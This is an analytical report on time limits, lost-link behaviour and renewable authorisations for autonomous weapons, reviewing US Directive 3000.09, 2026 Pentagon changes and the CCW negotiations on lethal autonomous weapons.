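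C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) accepts the Army's claim that the Spider is not a landmine, but only as long as a person stays in the loop and soldiers collect the munitions afterwards. The time limit on such a weapon therefore depends partly on the soldiers' discipline. If they leave in a hurry, the munitions stay behind, and only their self-destruct and self-deactivation features can make them safe.

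### Which safeguards need a working link?

SIPRI and the ICRC divide controls on autonomous weapons into limits on the weapon itself, control of its surroundings, and supervision by people. For a weapon that waits, designers also need to know which safeguards still work when nobody can reach it.

Requiring approval on contact, as with the Spider, lets a person judge the particular case, but only while the link works and the operator has time to look. The weapon must treat the lack of an answer as a refusal. If it strikes after a minute without a reply, the design is human on the loop, even if its maker calls it something else.

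A weapon with remote recall is allowed to strike until it receives an order to stop, so this safeguard fails when the communication link fails. Designers should make it easier to stop a weapon than to arm one, because a stop order forged by an enemy would only disable the weapon, while a forged arming order could kill people.

An expiring authorisation lapses at a set time unless somebody renews it. It works like a mine's timer, except that the owners can extend it, and it stops the weapon even if they have lost contact with it or forgotten that it exists. Until it expires, however, the authorisation does nothing to prevent a mistake. Renewal can also become a formality, for example if an officer renews 500 permissions with one click without checking whether the reasons for them still hold.

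Limits on the area, the type of target and the number of strikes need no link either. Commanders set them at launch, and the weapon enforces them with its own sensors and software. Work explains that the software in American autonomous weapons compares each object with a library of approved targets and does not attack anything not in it. A limit on the number of strikes is the most effective at returning the decision to a person, because a weapon that must wait for new permission after one strike gives its owners a chance to find out what it hit.

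One American weapon shows that such limits may not be enough. After the Gulf War of 1991, the US military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small munition for hunting mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles, and attack only targets in its library. It passed its tests, but according to Work, the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over a larger area or a longer search. A data link would have solved the problem but made the weapon more expensive and more vulnerable.

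A weapon can also stay dormant until people arm it. They then decide whether to use force near the end of the wait, when they can take account of recent facts. An interim policy from the US Department of War (2025), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, encourages the armed forces to consider buying barriers that troops can activate remotely against an "imminent or probable threat" and switch off when it subsides. A 2020 policy from the department described similar "on/off" systems.

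Dormancy can greatly reduce the risk of misidentification. The hypothetical weapon in an earlier example had a 77 per cent chance of at least one wrongful strike over two years. If its owners armed it for only ten days in that time, the chance would be about 2 per cent. But the arming order has to get through at the start of a crisis, when an enemy is most likely to be jamming. The order to switch off must also get through, unless the arming order expires automatically. A dormant munition also still contains explosives that somebody must eventually collect.

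### What should a weapon do when it loses contact?

Every weapon with a link to a human operator needs a rule for what it does when the link is lost. The people who write that rule decide in advance, because nobody will be able to decide once the link is gone. They have four main choices.

| On losing contact, the weapon | If the enemy is jamming to prepare an attack | If the war is over | Main drawback |
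|---|---|---|---|
| Holds fire until contact returns | The attack gets past it | It does not strike | It stays in place with its explosives |
| Returns to its base | The attack gets past it, but the weapon survives | It does not strike | Only vehicles can do this, and only with enough fuel |
| Shuts down for good | The attack gets past it, and the owners lose the weapon | It does not strike | A brief fault can waste a good weapon |
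| Continues its mission | It can stop the attack | It may strike anyway | Nobody can correct it |

Holding fire is generally the best choice for a weapon that stays in one place. This does little harm if the fault is brief, and the weapon can resume once its owners have confirmed its orders. For an uncrewed ship or aircraft, returning is often better because the owners recover it and can find out what went wrong. But it has to navigate home, perhaps through the same jamming, and an enemy might follow it. Loitering munitions usually cannot land and be reused, so for many of them the realistic alternative is to ditch in an empty area.

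Shutting down permanently best protects people who come across the weapon years later. Spider's record shows the problem with doing this after every short interruption. A force that lost half its new weapons to false alarms would soon want a less sensitive safeguard. Designers can combine the choices, for example by making a weapon hold fire as soon as it loses contact and shut down permanently after 30 days without contact.

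Continuing after the link is lost makes sense only if the owners would have been willing to release the weapon without a link. A missile seconds from a warship meets that test. If a weapon needs human approval on contact because civilians use the area, it should not continue, because the risk to them remains when the link is lost.

A weapon's response to lost contact should also depend on how long it has been out of contact. An aircraft that loses contact for two seconds behind a hill should not turn for home. After two months without contact, though, a weapon should not act as if its last message were current.

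### How long should a permission last?

An expiring authorisation must be long enough to cover ordinary communication failures but short enough to stop a weapon whose mission no longer makes sense. The following numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe any real system.

Suppose officers review the facts once in each permission period and, if nothing has changed, try once a day to send a renewal until it arrives. Each attempt fails 30 per cent of the time. A one-day permission allows only one attempt, so it lapses needlessly 30 per cent of the time. A seven-day permission allows seven attempts, and if the failures are independent, the chance that all seven fail is 0.3⁷, or about 0.02 per cent.

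Less frequent reviews slow the response to new facts. If a change is equally likely at any moment, it comes on average halfway between two reviews, so it goes unnoticed for an average of half a day with daily reviews and 3.5 days with weekly ones. When the officers notice the change, the weapon already has permission for the period that is just beginning. It stays active until that period ends unless a separate stop order gets through.

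| Length of permission | Chance of a needless lapse in each period | Average time before anyone notices a change | Average time before the weapon stops, without a stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30% | 0.5 days | 1.5 days |
| 2 days | 9% | 1 day | 3 days |
| 3 days | 2.7% | 1.5 days | 4.5 days |
| 7 days | 0.02% | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |

A one-day permission would leave the weapon inactive on about 110 days a year. A seven-day permission would lapse needlessly only about once in 88 years, but it could let the weapon keep operating for a week and a half after a ceasefire. Three days might look like a reasonable compromise.

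The owners could avoid most of the conflict by no longer tying the reviews to the length of the permission. They could check the facts every day and let each successful contact extend the permission to seven days from that moment. A change would go unnoticed for only half a day on average. The officers would then send a stop order, which has a 91 per cent chance of getting through in the first two attempts, so the weapon would stop on average a little under a day after the change. The expiry date would matter only if the link stayed down. This design works without a perfect link but requires enough staff to review the facts every day.

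### Why jamming changes the calculation

The figure of 0.02 per cent is correct only if a failure on Monday does not make a failure on Tuesday more likely. That may be roughly true of passing interference, but not of jamming, because an enemy who blocks the link on Monday will probably still want to block it on Tuesday. A broken antenna or a lost relay buoy also causes lasting failures.

Suppose the link works perfectly for 21 days and an enemy then jams it for nine. Over the 30 days, 30 per cent of the daily attempts fail, as before. But if a seven-day period is equally likely to begin on any day of this cycle, three of the 30 possible starting days put all seven attempts inside the jamming, so the chance of a needless lapse is 10 per cent, more than 450 times the earlier figure. Trying ten times a day would not help during those nine days.

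Jamming also affects many weapons at once. If 500 weapons had one-day permissions and failures were independent, about 150 would be inactive on an average day. They would be in random places, and the rest could cover some of the gaps. With nine days of jamming, all 500 would work for most of the month but become inactive together, at a time the enemy chose.

### Could an enemy disarm the weapons by cutting the link?

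The main military objection to any safeguard that stops a weapon when it loses contact is that an enemy could open a path through the weapons by blocking their messages for long enough, without having to find or destroy them. The barrier would then fail under attack, when its owners needed it. The American service chiefs had a similar concern about a Spider without its override.

One reply is to give the weapon a longer permission. If each contact renewed the permission for 30 days, nine days of jamming would not disarm the weapon. The owners would have to accept that they could not call it off during the jamming either. This may be less dangerous in a ceasefire, because an enemy that has agreed to stop fighting has good reason to let the stop order reach weapons that threaten its ships. The enemy has no such reason to help if civilians have moved into the area, and a ceasefire would not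 restore contact with a weapon whose antenna is broken.

Jamming for a week is also much harder than jamming for an hour. A jammer has to transmit, so the weapons' owners can locate and attack it. They would also notice that a whole group of weapons had stopped communicating, and could send aircraft or ships to find out why. But this depends on having forces nearby, and waiting weapons are most attractive in places where their owners have none.

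The enemy also cannot easily tell whether the jamming has worked. A weapon that is holding fire looks the same as one that is armed, so sending a ship through is risky unless the enemy knows how long the permissions last. The weapon may therefore still deter the enemy for a while after it can no longer strike. However, an enemy could find out whether it is armed by sending a cheap uncrewed boat that it is willing to lose.

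These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. If an enemy can jam a strait for months, or if the weapons sit on the seabed and rarely have contact anyway, any expiry date short enough to protect civilians may also be short enough for the enemy to exploit. The owners then have to choose between losing some of the weapon's military value and letting it act on old instructions. SIPRI recommends that new rules focus on people's obligations rather than technical fixes. That is good advice here, because people still have to judge how much risk to civilians a barrier is worth, however the timer is set.

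A partial solution is to let the weapon continue under stricter limits when it loses contact. An uncrewed ship that could normally ask its operators about any suspicious vessel might, without a link, be allowed to attack only once, and only a large warship inside a zone closed to civilian traffic. It would let many real targets pass, such as small attack boats, but an enemy could no longer rely on jamming for safe passage. The Spider's override would instead have loosened the limits, letting anyone who touched a tripwire set off the munitions when jamming made them hardest for the operator to control.

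## What have governments ordered or agreed about time limits and later decisions?

Governments decide whether their armed forces must use the timers, recall links or expiring permissions that engineers can build into weapons. Two official texts address the question in some detail: the US military's directive on autonomous weapons, and the draft rules that governments were negotiating in Geneva in December 2025. Both cover how long a weapon may operate, but neither sets a limit in hours or days or includes a general requirement for a new human decision after launch.

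### The American rule on time

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires tests before a weapon is used. The tests must give the department confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area that match its commanders' and operators' intentions. If the weapon can't do this, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". For most new autonomous weapons, three senior officials check the design against this rule before formal development begins.

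The rule works much like an expiring authorisation. A weapon sent to search a strait for six hours must then stop or request human input. But the commander chooses the time limit, which could be a year because the directive sets no maximum.

It is also unclear what the time limit applies to, because the directive does not define "engagement". If an engagement runs only from the selection of a target to the strike, a weapon could wait 200 days and then select and hit a boat within 40 seconds, and the rule would limit only the 40 seconds. The Pentagon probably means the whole period in which the weapon may attack, since a limit on the area would make little sense for a single dive at a single target. But a commander who wanted to leave a weapon out for longer could defend the narrow reading.

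The directive also doesn't specify whether "intentions" means those at launch or the present ones, an ambiguity it shares with Scharre's definition of failure. It calls an engagement unintended if it hits people or things that its commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". Present intentions are the more sensible choice, because the people who launched the weapon may have moved to other jobs, and an armed force has little reason to keep following their earlier wishes.

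The directive excludes mines, so the American weapons that can wait longest do not have to meet even this flexible rule. The Hammerhead, the Navy's planned successor to the CAPTOR, would presumably count as a mine.

### "Appropriate" judgement on a year-long mission

Designers must also let the people who command and operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. The Service adds that human judgement means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately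 vague.

Flexibility is useful in a directive that covers both a ship's defensive gun and a drone that hunts radars, but it gives little guidance for a year-long mission. Suppose two commanders each send an armed uncrewed ship to watch an enemy port for a year. The first decides in January how, when, where and why the ship may fire, and never reconsiders. The second has an officer review the reasons every month. Both could claim to have exercised appropriate judgement, and an inspector could not use that phrase to show that the first commander had done too little.

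Some of the directive's other requirements are more relevant to weapons that wait a long time. Operators must have feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions off. If the weapon uses AI, the armed forces must be able to disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways. Before the weapon is fielded, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its operating environment that could contribute to failures.

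This monitoring is the closest the directive comes to requiring anyone to reconsider a deployment. But its purpose is to keep a type of weapon safe and reliable, so the people responsible might monitor every software fault in a fleet of uncrewed ships without asking whether a particular ship should still be outside a particular port. The monitoring might not pick up a ceasefire, because a ceasefire is not a fault in the weapon.

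The rules on senior review have the same gap. Officials must approve a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved before. The list does not include mission lifetime. A weapon whose endurance was extended from nine hours to nine months would encounter roughly 700 times as many objects in waters with the same traffic, but the Pentagon would have to review it again only if it treated the longer stay as a new kind of mission or environment.

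Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects rather than people. A ship could therefore spend months at sea with such a weapon on board without senior officials ever having considered whether the weapon's supervisors could stay alert for that long. The ordinary tests and legal reviews would still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

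Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, so it matters when a human choice of target stops counting. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may now search for them one by one, because the formation a person selected no longer exists and the drones would have to identify which tanks had belonged to it.

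That doubt arises after only 20 minutes. The directive's examples of a specific target group include "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels", and it sets no limit on how long the selection remains valid. A weapon an officer released against a flotilla in March could arguably still count as semi-autonomous in August, after other ships have replaced half of the original ones. The Just Security article recommends that the Pentagon define a target group more tightly. A time limit on the selection would fit naturally in that definition, although the article does not propose one.

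### What the directive requires when contact is lost

The directive does not require a weapon to hold fire, return, shut down or carry on when it loses its link. It lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. They do not have to reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A weapon that keeps attacking without a link can therefore comply, provided the Pentagon considers the risk of hitting the wrong thing acceptable.

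The time rule fills part of this gap. A weapon that reaches the end of its permitted time and can't contact an operator has to stop, because it can't get further input. The commander's choice of time frame therefore limits how long a weapon may fight without contact. If the commander allows six hours, that period is six hours at most, but if the commander allows a year, the enemy could jam the weapon after one month and nobody might be able to correct it for another eleven months.

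### Changes in Washington in 2026

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, ordered the executive branch to speed up its use of AI in intelligence and war. According to Just Security, it gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon had not replaced the 2023 version by early December.

An unpublished revision is possible. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days and explain it. But the notice does not have to be made public.

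The Pentagon has already revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The military approved the new edition in April, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A chapter on the future envisages a move from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

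In this report's terms, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Speed is a good reason for this move when missiles are seconds away from a ship, but a much weaker one when a weapon has been waiting for months, and people monitor badly over such long periods. The doctrine's drafters recognised that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and called for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but did not supply any.

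The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Officials left the phrase "in the loop" out of the 2023 directive, and the first half of the reply is ambiguous in the way Horowitz described. A "critical operational decision" could be the approval of one strike or an order, given months earlier, to send the weapon out.

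Congress has mostly asked for information. The Congressional Research Service lists a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, required through 2029, and a duty to notify Congress of any waiver of the directive's senior review. Neither requirement limits how long a weapon may operate, and the yearly report would help with that question only if it included mission lifetimes.

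Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which may eventually influence these rules. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November memo that sets the timetable. The Pentagon is to direct the services on robotics career fields by 4 December, discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command is to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not act.

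The command's mission includes delivering "persistent combat power", so it will probably have to deal with weapons that stay in place for a long time. The new career fields could supply some of the people needed to oversee them. None of the milestones Vincent lists covers who may renew a weapon's permission or order it to stop. After a ceasefire, a single headquarters could at least send a stop order to hundreds of weapons at once.

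Suppliers have also tried to impose limits. The AI company Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, which led to an open dispute in February 2026. Just Security cites the dispute as a reason to clarify the directive's definitions, because companies can't foresee the consequences of a position stated in vague terms. Such an assurance depends on who selects the target, and would not limit how long ago the target was selected. It would keep Claude out of a drone that searches for its own targets for five minutes, but perhaps not out of a weapon still pursuing a flotilla that an officer selected months ago.

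### The Geneva draft

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose protocols include the limits on scattered mines. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent three years on a draft that the chair revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, contains the clearest statement on duration. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

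Under this draft, states should make sure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". These four limits belong together because the risk of a long wait depends heavily on the target and the traffic in the area.

The clause is still fairly weak. It uses "should", and the draft gives no figure in hours or days, so a government could limit a mission to two years and still claim to have followed the clause. The same convention's mine protocol does set numerical deadlines, but scattered mines are much simpler to regulate because nearly all of them behave alike and their users want them to block a piece of ground for a while. A single deadline for every autonomous weapon would have to cover missile interceptors, loitering munitions and uncrewed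 ships. Governments that disagree about whether to have binding rules at all would find it hard to agree on that number.

A stricter rule in the same draft also sets no numerical time limit. It prohibits using these weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Long missions are harder to reconcile with this rule because a commander can usually foresee the next half hour much better than the next year. A state could therefore argue that some long deployments are already unlawful, even without an agreed maximum duration.

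The draft's provision on decisions after launch is weaker than many campaigners want. States should make sure that they can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner" and/or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" lets states choose either protection, although the two work against different dangers. A weapon with a timer but no radio would comply, even though nobody could stop it early after a ceasefire. A weapon with a radio but no timer would also comply, even if the enemy could jam the radio.

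Other clauses would limit the weapon to a defined area and to military objects, and stop it from significantly changing its own mission without human involvement. A human would have to assess the legal obligations, including those on selecting targets. The draft does not specify when, so the human could make that assessment only on the day of launch, or repeat it each month.

### What survived in September

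The experts formally adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, although the talks ran into the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the result as significantly watered down and blames Russia and the United States, among others. A week later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

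Public accounts of the final text do not confirm the wording of the clause on duration, but several signs suggest that some version of it survived. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the group had already agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. On 3 September 2026, the day before adoption, the chair went through the latest changes. In an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he describes part of the paragraph on human control as essentially in line with the 2023 report, with some clarification.

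The lettering of the sub-paragraphs also suggests that negotiators kept the clause on duration. In the December draft, that clause came directly before the one about changes to a weapon's mission. The mission clause was apparently sub-paragraph (d) of paragraph 37 on 3 September, and it was still (d) when Turkey referred to it the next day, although the paragraph had become number 36. If negotiators had deleted the duration clause, the letter would probably have changed. Human Rights Watch does not include duration in its list of cuts.

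None of this is proof, because the delegates held another session after Turkey spoke and could have cut a word from a clause without moving it. The table shows what can be established about the main points.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Needed to comply with the law | Remains |
| Duration, targets, area and number of engagements | States should limit them | Probably remains; wording unconfirmed |
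| Changes by the weapon to its own mission | No significant change without a person | Remained on 4 September, when Turkey cited it |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | States should provide one or both | Unconfirmed |
| Design and development | States must apply the rules here as well as in use | Gone |
| Ethical considerations | The chain of command should have regard to them | Gone |
| Law that control must serve | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Narrower: only humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch |
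| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent, but in the draft by August 2026 | Gone |

Two of the losses matter especially for long-endurance weapons, and the first is the predictability requirement. In August, the ICRC (2026) had argued that this requirement, together with the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice. The ban seems to have stayed in the text, since Turkey still listed its paragraph number on the last day. But without the predictability requirement, a government has less reason to show how a weapon would behave in its tenth month.

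The second is the narrower scope. If a weapon strikes a warship after a war ends, the main objection may come from the UN Charter rather than humanitarian law. The chair's summary of the text refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly broader than Human Rights Watch suggests. Neither version clearly covers a weapon that strikes after the armed conflict has ended, which weapons with long mission lifetimes are the most likely to do.

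The final text also has a new description of the weapons it covers. In an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair says the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The description covers a weapon if the people planning the attack give it a category of targets and it decides which ones to attack, but not if it attacks a specific group of targets they have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. This is close to the American distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. Like that distinction, it sets no time limit, at least in the chair's explanation, after which a formation no longer counts as chosen.

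Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, stated its interpretation of the text before adoption. Its delegate said the references to control and human judgement did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the text did not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised.

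Turkey's first point is reasonable, and few people would dispute it for a short flight. A government can reject constant control and still require later decisions, such as having an officer renew a weapon's permission every week or approve each strike when there is time. The second point is more troublesome for long missions, because "previously authorised" could mean a minute ago or a year ago. Turkey also stated that the text creates no new legal standards, so it would probably resist reading a renewal requirement into the text.

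### The Review Conference and what each side wants

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Human Rights Watch reports that 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules by September. Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 parties. That is a majority, but the conference works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most of the others want.

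NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

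The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) describes the outcome as a two-year mandate for a group of experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The instrument could be a binding protocol but does not have to be, and the mandate itself places no new restriction on any weapon. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

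Governments have argued much more about whether rules should bind them than about how long a weapon may wait. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records comments that Russia, Britain, Austria and China made on the experts' report at a preparatory meeting in September. None of them mentioned duration, but their general positions suggest what each might accept.

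Russia's delegate said that human control was important but that states should choose its forms and methods, and he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. On that view, each government would set its own time limits, or none. Britain and China wanted a mandate with broad support and did not commit to particular controls. The United States has the most developed national rule, which leaves the time frame to commanders. An international clause asking states to limit duration would not oblige the Pentagon to change much unless it specified a number.

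Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control and warned that another round of discussion would not solve the outstanding problems. It wanted the agreed elements to become the basis of a protocol. If those elements include the clause on duration, a binding version would at least require governments to set some limit. Human control "always" could also mean much more, such as a working link throughout the mission, but the Austrian delegate did not specify.

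The ICRC comes closest to a definite position on time limits. Its December 2025 paper called for strict limits on how long a weapon operates, as well as on its targets, area and number of strikes. The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) then urged governments to keep the existing elements and add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The second addition would help when a weapon waits a long time before striking, although it would not prevent an attack after the war had ended.

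After the conference, the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly in October. That was far more than the 76 that had supported negotiations within the CCW in September. The General Assembly can decide by vote, so supporters could in principle start talks outside the CCW, but the states with the most advanced weapons might then stay away.

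Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaign groups, focuses on targets and human control. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the coalition wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Its delegates argued at the March session that nobody can take meaningful responsibility for a weapon without meaningful control over it (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). A weapon that has been out of contact for months would probably not meet that requirement, but the coalition does not derive a time limit from it.

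Before the conference, the coalition had joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that they wanted to move quickly because armed forces are already testing and deploying these weapons, and late rules will have to replace established practice. The experts now have until 2028 to finish. If the American command keeps to its timetable, it will have been operating for about a year by then, and its officers will have had to decide for themselves how long a weapon may wait before someone reviews its orders.
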